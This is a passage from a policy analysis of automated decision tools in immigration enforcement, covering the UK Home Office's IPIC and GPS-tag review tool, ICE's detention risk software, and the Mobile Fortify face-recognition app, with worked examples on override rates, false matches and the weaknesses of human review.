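The extra work also changes how sure a caseworker needs to be. Let *p* be the caseworker's estimate of the chance that a recommendation is wrong. Let *B* be the effort that the caseworker thinks it worth spending to get one case right, and *c* the extra effort of a rejection. If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting seem equally bad, rejecting is worthwhile when

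*p* > ½ + *c* ÷ (2*B*)

If rejecting a recommendation takes no extra effort, the caseworker rejects any that is more likely wrong than right. If rejecting takes five extra minutes and a correct decision seems worth ten minutes of work, the caseworker rejects only when at least 75% sure the recommendation is wrong. If a correct decision seems worth less than five minutes, as it might late on a Friday with forty files left, the caseworker accepts even a recommendation that is certainly wrong. Real caseworkers don't calculate like this, and many would reject an obvious mistake however long it took, so they are most likely to accept a wrong recommendation when they are unsure about it.

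The pressure to avoid extra work differs from automation bias because a caseworker may see that a recommendation is doubtful and accept it anyway. Removing the extra work would therefore help much more than training on the limits of software.

The difference in correction times is harder to assess. A caseworker who wrongly accepts a recommendation may trigger action against someone, whereas wrongly rejecting one usually changes nothing. On that basis, acceptances should have the longer correction period. The Home Office may have a practical reason for the difference, such as another team starting work on accepted cases.

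Easily accepted recommendations are more dangerous when the underlying records contain errors. Privacy International says the Home Office has listed people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status in thousands of cases. Even a rule that works as intended will then recommend action against the wrong person. The caseworker can catch the error by comparing the record with a passport copy or an old decision letter, but if they accept the recommendation, nothing in writing shows whether anyone checked. The person concerned is unlikely to point out the error, because the Home Office did not tell people that IPIC was processing their data.

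### The Home Office's reply

In statements quoted in the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office denies that IPIC makes decisions. It says that the tool only gives recommendations, does not use profiling and was not trained on data. The department encourages staff to reject a recommendation when the action is not appropriate and sets "no targets on levels of accept and rejects". Staff who accept a recommendation must still enter the action in the main casework system for it to take effect.

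This last point is the best part of the reply, because the second step gives somebody another chance to notice a mistake, and a caseworker who accepted a recommendation too quickly might reconsider. The step is a second review if a colleague examines the file afresh, but it is only data entry if the same caseworker copies the accepted action across a minute later. The Home Office also says a person reviews every recommendation that leads to a decision affecting an irregular migrant.

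The absence of targets for accepting recommendations matters less, because a manager who counts only how many cases each person clears in a week still rewards the faster choice. Having to fill in a box for each rejection also works against the encouragement to reject.

In November 2024, the Information Commissioner accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC when deciding whether the department could keep parts of the documents secret. He read the withheld material and agreed that publishing it would probably help people evade immigration control. The ruling is good evidence of what the user guides say, but he did not examine how caseworkers behave, including how carefully they review recommendations.

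The Home Office checks all its data and business rules once a year by taking a random sample from a feature or rule. These checks can reveal a rule that picks out the wrong people, but the Home Office's description includes no independent check of caseworkers' decisions.

Neither the Home Office's statements nor Privacy International's accounts give the share of recommendations that staff accept. The figure should be easy to produce, because staff can change their choices later, which requires the software to store them. A breakdown by office, rule and time of day would be more informative than the total. For example, if caseworkers rejected 12% of recommendations in the morning and 3% at the end of a shift, differences between the files would be unlikely to explain the gap.

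### GPS tags and the harm score

The August 2025 complaint also covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which the Home Office uses in its three-monthly reviews of whether someone on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. The tool can recommend that the person keep the tag or switch to a tracking device that isn't attached to the body. It can also generate a "harm score", which sets the minimum period before the person can switch.

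According to Privacy International, the reviewer can only accept or reject the recommendation. Rejecting "keep the ankle tag" leads to a different device that still tracks the person around the clock, so a reviewer who thinks the person needs no tracking cannot choose that through the tool.

If the harm score fixes the minimum period automatically, nobody reviews that part of the decision, even if an official studies every quarterly recommendation closely. Privacy International argues that this amounts to a solely automated decision. An unpublished policy also seems to treat any period when a tag is out of contact as a breach of bail, and the tool uses those breaches to assess the person's compliance. A weak battery could then count against the wearer, and a reviewer who saw only the number of breaches would have little reason to suspect the battery.

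Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025) also makes wider claims, including that the Home Office lacked a clear legal basis for the processing and never carried out a data protection impact assessment for the tagging tool. The group asked the ICO to order the Home Office to stop using both tools, or at least to make their use lawful. Computer Weekly noted that the group's earlier complaint about GPS tagging had succeeded. The ICO does not appear to have announced a decision on the 2025 complaint. Chiusi's *Automated Discrimination* (October 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, still listed IPIC among the tools in the immigration system and called it "opaque".

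### When the American software stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced its Risk Classification Assessment nationwide in 2013. After an arrest, an officer entered facts about the person's criminal record, family ties, immigration history and health. The software rated the person's danger to the public and risk of absconding, then recommended detention or release, or left the choice to a supervisor. Officers could disagree with its recommendations. In 2015, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general criticised the tool as time-consuming and ineffective at determining whom to release.

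In June 2018, Reuters reported that ICE had changed the software in 2017 so that it no longer recommended release for anyone. The change followed President Trump's orders of January 2017, which called for much wider detention. Officers could still release people, but they now had to do so against the software's recommendation or without its support. Reuters also found that the number of people without a criminal record whom ICE detained had roughly tripled from 2016 to 2017. The software change can't explain all of that rise, since ICE was also arresting many more people who had no record.

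Better evidence comes from a lawsuit that the New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, filed against ICE in February 2020 on behalf of José Velesaca and other detainees. According to their figures, ICE's New York office released about 47% of the people whom the tool rated low-risk between 2013 and June 2017. From then until September 2019, it released about 3%.

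These figures compare people with the same rating, so a rise in the number of arrests can't explain the fall in releases. The mix of people within the low-risk group may have changed, but hardly enough to take releases from nearly half to almost none. It is harder to say how much of the fall came from the altered software, because the managers' wishes also favored detention at the time. The lawsuit accused the office of having a policy of releasing nobody, and officers who knew what their managers wanted might have detained people whatever the software recommended.

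On 31 March 2020, Judge Alvin Hellerstein ordered ICE's New York office to stop applying a no-release policy and to consider each person individually. The order was preliminary, a kind judges can make when the claimants are likely to win, and covered only that office. Detainees could still ask an immigration judge for release on bond, but they had to wait in jail for the hearing.

### What a new default does to the override rate

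A hypothetical example separates the effect of the recommendation from that of pressure by managers. Suppose the software assesses 1,000 people, not counting the cases it leaves to supervisors. At first it recommends releasing 200 and detaining 800. Then ICE removes the release option. Officers reject one recommendation in ten in both periods.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
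| Recommended for release | 200 | 0 |
| Recommended for detention | 800 | 1,000 |
| Released when officers reject one in ten of each | 260 | 100 |
| Override rate needed to release 260 people | 10% | 26% |

Releases fall by more than 60%, although officers are as willing to disagree with the software as before. To keep making the same decisions, they would have to override it more than twice as often. An inspector who saw the override rate rise from 10% to 26% might conclude that officers had started to defy the software, even though their decisions had not changed. If the rate stayed at 10%, it would look reassuring, but 160 more people would be in detention.

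The direction of the overrides matters as much as their number. Before the change, officers who rejected 100 of the 1,000 recommendations, an override rate of 10%, could have released as few as 100 people or as many as 300. They would have released 100 if every override detained someone the software had recommended releasing, and 300 if every override released someone it had recommended detaining.

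*The Human Factor*, by Robert Koulish and Ernesto Calvo, studies ICE officers who dissented from the algorithm. After the 2017 change, the software never recommended release, so an officer who wanted to detain everybody agreed with it every time, and only more lenient officers showed up as dissenters. Any comparison of dissent before and after the change has to account for this, because the records could make officers look more lenient than before even as detention was rising. Spain's VioGén also lets officers disagree in only one direction, but there they can only add protection for the woman.

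Differences between offices can be misread in the same way. An office where officers override 2% of detention recommendations may have more dangerous detainees or stricter managers than one where they override 15%. Comparing people with the same rating, as the New York lawsuit did, removes some of this uncertainty. Sending the same anonymised files to officers in several places would remove more.

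British managers can influence decisions in a similar way through IPIC's filters, without changing the rules. Suppose that 1,000 people are eligible for an enforcement visit, half of them from one country, and that staff have time to consider 100. If a manager filters for that country, all 100 recommendations will concern its citizens. Caseworkers can study each file carefully and reject the unsuitable ones, but they cannot add people the filter excluded. If the filter discriminates, only someone who compares the list with the whole pool of eligible people will see it.

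### The case for requiring reasons

A reasonable argument for making officers explain why they depart from a recommendation is that two people in the same position should not get different results because one officer is kinder or more suspicious than another. Green's evidence includes American judges who often treated Black and white defendants differently even when they had the same risk score. Officers who have to write down a reason may notice that they don't have a good one, and a supervisor who reads many of these reasons may find that one officer's exceptions all favour the same nationality.

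Written reasons also help the Home Office fix the software. If forty caseworkers reject the same IPIC rule because it picks out people with a pending appeal, the Home Office can correct the rule. It could not identify the fault from a count of rejections alone.

So the requirement probably prevents some bad rejections as well as some good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the recommendations are right, and the Home Office has published nothing that would establish this for IPIC. The argument also holds only if the recommendation is a fair starting point. If a rule or filter is biased against one nationality, a caseworker who accepts everything it produces will be consistent without ever having to give an explanation.

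The American case shows why that assumption matters. While the software could recommend release, a duty to justify departures from its recommendations would have made officers explain why they were detaining someone it had recommended releasing. After 2017, when it could no longer recommend release, officers would have had to justify letting someone go, so the same rule would have favored detention instead of protecting liberty.

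An agency can require officers to give written reasons whenever they detain someone, start a removal or keep a person on an ankle tag, instead of only when they disagree with the software. Changing the software's default recommendation would then no longer change which decisions need written reasons. Officers would have more to write, however, and if they have to justify every detention, they may soon paste in the same sentence each time.

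A less time-consuming version would ask for reasons for every rejection and for a random sample of acceptances, which the software would select only after the caseworker had decided. The caseworker in the earlier example rejects six of 60 recommendations and accepts 54. At four minutes each, explaining one in ten acceptances would take about 22 minutes a day, nearly as long as explaining the six rejections. Rejecting a recommendation would still take more work on average than accepting one, but caseworkers who accepted a doubtful recommendation would know they might have to justify it.

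## Face scans by US immigration agents in the field

Since May 2025, ICE agents who stop a stranger in the street have been able to photograph the person's face with Mobile Fortify, a phone app that searches government databases for a match. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) developed the app, and its agents use it too. Both agencies belong to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

404 Media revealed the app in June 2025 in *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*, a report based on leaked emails. One email told deportation staff to use the app to "identify people whose identity ICE officers do not know", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

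### From the photograph to the name

DHS described the procedure in a privacy threshold analysis of February 2025, a short form that helps it decide whether a tool needs a fuller privacy review. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarises this document, and 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* describes the user manuals. Together they give these steps:

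1. The agent photographs the person's face. ICE does not let people decline.
2. The app sends the picture to CBP's Traveler Verification Service, which normally checks the faces of people entering or leaving the country.
3. If the service finds a match, the agent sees a name, date of birth, nationality, immigration file number and whether an immigration judge has ordered the person's deportation.
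4. If it finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints, which the app compares with the US government's largest biometric database.
5. DHS keeps the pictures and fingerprints for 15 years, even if they match nothing.

Agents may scan anyone, including US citizens. The manuals give the gallery's size as 200 million images. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) gives a much higher figure for the databases behind the app, perhaps because that figure includes several pictures of the same person or images in systems that a single scan does not search.

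The gallery's size matters most for people who are not in it, such as someone who crossed the border without meeting an official. Any match for them is wrong. In London, the Met's cameras gave about one false alert per 5.5 billion comparisons. At that rate, a search of 200 million images would wrongly match about 3.6% of people not in the gallery, and a search of 1.2 billion would wrongly match about 20%. Mobile Fortify uses different software and may search only part of the gallery, so its rate could be much lower or higher.

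### Who checks the match

The agent appears to be the only person who reviews a match. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, the department's public list of its AI tools, says that CBP runs the matching software and that the app "simply displays the results to ICE users". ICE did not train, test or evaluate the software itself. The inventory entry mentions no face examiner or second officer who must confirm a match before an arrest. In London, by contrast, an operator at a screen can advise the officer in the street.

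Like the officers in London, ICE agents can question the person in front of them. They can also hold the person while they check, but may be under pressure to move on. One agent testified in Oregon that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. In an eight-hour shift, that would leave an average of an hour for each arrest, including travel and paperwork.

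The app also offers a good independent check, fingerprints, but the procedure calls for it only when the face search finds nothing. If the search finds the wrong person, agents have a name and no instruction to look further. Fingerprints would help most in this case, because comparing them with the named person's stored prints would usually expose the mistake. Agents could choose to do this, but requiring it after every match would mean it happens even when they have no doubts.

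Local police who work for ICE have a similar app, the Task Force Module. Its privacy document gives a launch date of September 2025, and about 1,300 police agencies belong to the programme it serves, according to NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026). After a scan, the app shows the officer either an instruction to "not detain or arrest" the person or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) quotes Nate Wessler of the ACLU, who objects that local police have no training in immigration decisions.

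The reference code brings a second agency into the decision, which could be a safeguard if someone at ICE compares the two faces. If they only read out the file attached to the code, nobody has checked the match. The local officer can't easily check it, because an instruction or a code gives the officer nothing to compare with the person's face or papers.

### When a birth certificate contradicts the app

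ICE has told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of someone's immigration status and that agents should trust it over a birth certificate, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. The article reports ICE's statements to lawmakers, not a published policy. The department's own inventory describes the results more cautiously, as "possible matches".

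CBP is also more cautious with its own software. The *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), which the Electronic Privacy Information Center and other groups signed, says that CBP checks other sources, such as federal identity documents, when there is a problem with a match. The groups knew of no other American law enforcement agency that let staff treat a face match as final.

Agents who follow the rule ICE reportedly described to lawmakers cannot catch a false match, however skilled or careful they are.

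The rule is also wrong for the cases it is meant to settle, in which a person's papers contradict the app. In an invented example, agents scan 900 US citizens and 100 people with deportation orders. The app identifies all 100 correctly but wrongly matches nine of the citizens to someone with a deportation order, so it is right about 99% of the people scanned. All nine citizens show genuine birth certificates, and five of the people with deportation orders show false ones. The app is therefore wrong about nine of the 14 people whose papers contradict it.

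Always trusting the certificate would be wrong in the other five cases, and ICE is right that documents can be forged or borrowed. That risk is a reason to take fingerprints or call the office that issued the certificate rather than ignore it.

Even a correct match does not establish that someone can be deported. It leads to a government record, which may be out of date if the person has since become a citizen or gained the right to stay. The agent therefore has to check whether the record belongs to this person and whether it is still true. A birth certificate or naturalisation paper is evidence on both questions.

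### Two names for one woman in Oregon

The best-documented error comes from an arrest in Woodburn, Oregon, on 30 October 2025. ICE agents were watching an apartment complex that one of them called "target rich". They saw a man get into a white van, looked up its number plate and concluded that the owner was on a target list. They followed the van without confirming who was driving, and detained a woman identified in court papers as M-J-M-A-.

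An officer photographed a detained woman and ran the picture through Mobile Fortify. The app returned a "similar person", and the officer later testified to being unsure whether it was her. Truthout's *Newly Released Footage Highlights ICE’s Use of Facial Recognition Technology* reports that this person was called Maria, which was not the detained woman's name. A second search returned a different person. 404 Media, which obtained testimony from a CBP official, reports that both names were wrong.

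The officer had good reason to doubt the first result and did not treat it as definitive. ICE still took the woman to a detention centre in Tacoma, Washington, and released her within days, after her lawyers had gone to court. If agents have already decided to make an arrest, a reviewer can recognise a wrong match without changing what happens to the person.

District Judge Mustafa Kasubhai set out these events in an opinion of 27 February 2026. He noted that an image search could not establish someone's identity and that only fingerprinting would give certainty, according to Biometric Update. He also warned that the data behind ICE's tools could lead agents to people lawfully in the country.

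His order bars immigration agents in Oregon from making arrests without a warrant unless they first find probable cause that the particular person is likely to escape before they can get one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. Agents must also record the facts behind each such arrest, and the government must report to the court every thirty days. The order does not restrict the app. The government argued that a January memo from ICE's acting director, which told agents to assess and document the likelihood of escape, had already solved the problem, but the judge was not convinced that agents had changed their practice.

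The order is preliminary, and the government appealed in April. In June, the judge certified the case as a class action, and it was still active in November, according to Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. The reports he ordered could help show how agents use face matches, if agents mention the matches in them.

### Other scans and lawsuits

Truthout, citing a lawsuit in Illinois, reports that DHS agents have used Mobile Fortify more than 100,000 times. If 1% of those scans had matched the wrong person, agents would have received about 1,000 false matches. The true number is unknown, because the total does not show how many scans produced a match, how many matches agents rejected, or how many people they arrested afterwards.

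A few other cases have become public. The groups that signed the letter on Mobile Fortify cite a report that ICE wrongly decided a US citizen "could be deported based on biometric confirmation of his identity". Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy* describes an incident alleged in a lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago. A 16-year-old stopped on his bicycle told agents that he was a citizen but had left his school ID behind. One agent allegedly asked another, "Can you do facial?", and the other pointed a phone at him. A teenager who has no ID with him has to rely on the agent to question a wrong result.

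Nine Democratic senators asked ICE to stop using the app in September 2025, citing bias, errors and threats to free speech. ICE has continued to use it.

Another lawsuit concerns matches that may be accurate. In July 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and three citizens sued DHS, ICE and CBP for allegedly collecting records on people who protest against immigration agents or watch them at work. EPIC's *Complaint* (2026) describes a Border Patrol agent who got out of his car in Minnesota to tell one of the three citizens, Nicole Cleland, that he had "facial recognition". It alleges that DHS uses such records to retaliate, for example by cancelling observers' access to faster airport checks.

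These are allegations, but Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin acknowledged at a congressional hearing in June that the department had used face recognition on protesters. He said it had identified people who attended protests in both Oregon and New Jersey. The administration denies keeping a database of protesters.

### The department's defence

DHS told NPR that its methods are constitutional and that ICE uses technology "while respecting civil liberties and privacy interests". In its inventory, the department says that agents in the field often have little information and have to search several separate systems to identify someone. It says the app does this in one step, which makes identification faster and helps protect victims as well as enforce immigration law.

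A fast search can also benefit the person stopped. An agent who doubts someone's story might otherwise take them to an office for fingerprinting, while a correct scan could end the encounter in the street. The instruction to "not detain or arrest" in the police version could protect people in this way. But the benefit depends on how often the app is right and what agents do when it is wrong. Eight months after launch, the department's inventory still listed testing as "in-progress".

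### The White House rules on high-impact AI

When DHS announced a face recognition directive in September 2023, it said that a match could not be the sole basis for any law enforcement or civil enforcement action. That would have ruled out treating a result as definitive. EPIC alleges that DHS has since rescinded the directive, along with a 2016 privacy policy on mobile apps.

The main federal rules now come from a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It classes an AI tool as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that agencies must test such a tool before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it for harm, train the people who use it, and provide a fail-safe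 and a way to appeal. An agency that had not met these requirements by 3 April 2026 had to "safely discontinue" the tool. An agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements in writing, and small, short pilots are exempt.

DHS rated Mobile Fortify high-impact. In the January 2026 inventory, ICE listed all of these safeguards as still in progress, including training and the appeal process. Agents had been scanning people since May 2025. The memorandum allowed this because its deadline was still two months away, but people scanned up to that point had no established way to contest a match.

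DHS published an updated inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop reports that the department had generally filled in the missing sections for high-impact tools. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, asked what had happened between April and July to tools whose safeguards DHS had not yet documented. Under the memorandum, DHS should not have been using any tool that still lacked those safeguards.

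A completed entry is also weaker evidence than it looks. Before the app's launch, DHS's inspector general found that the department had no formal process for validating the information in its AI reports, according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI, privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*.

An agency can also avoid the requirements by changing a tool's label. In July, ICE moved its number plate reader back to pilot status and deleted the section on safeguards, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. In January, DHS had decided that 46 tools were not high-impact, even though the memorandum presumes that tools in their categories are, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Its usual reason was that the tool only supported a decision made by staff.

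One of the 46 was Elite, a map-based app that helps ICE find people. DHS said it only produced addresses, which were not a principal basis for any significant decision. But agents in the Oregon case testified that they had used Elite to help choose where to make arrests, and that its leads were "generally speaking" not accurate. The agents made the final decision in Woodburn, which is enough to support the department's reading of the rule. Under that reading, a tool can be exempt from the requirement to train and supervise the person using it because that person makes the final decision.
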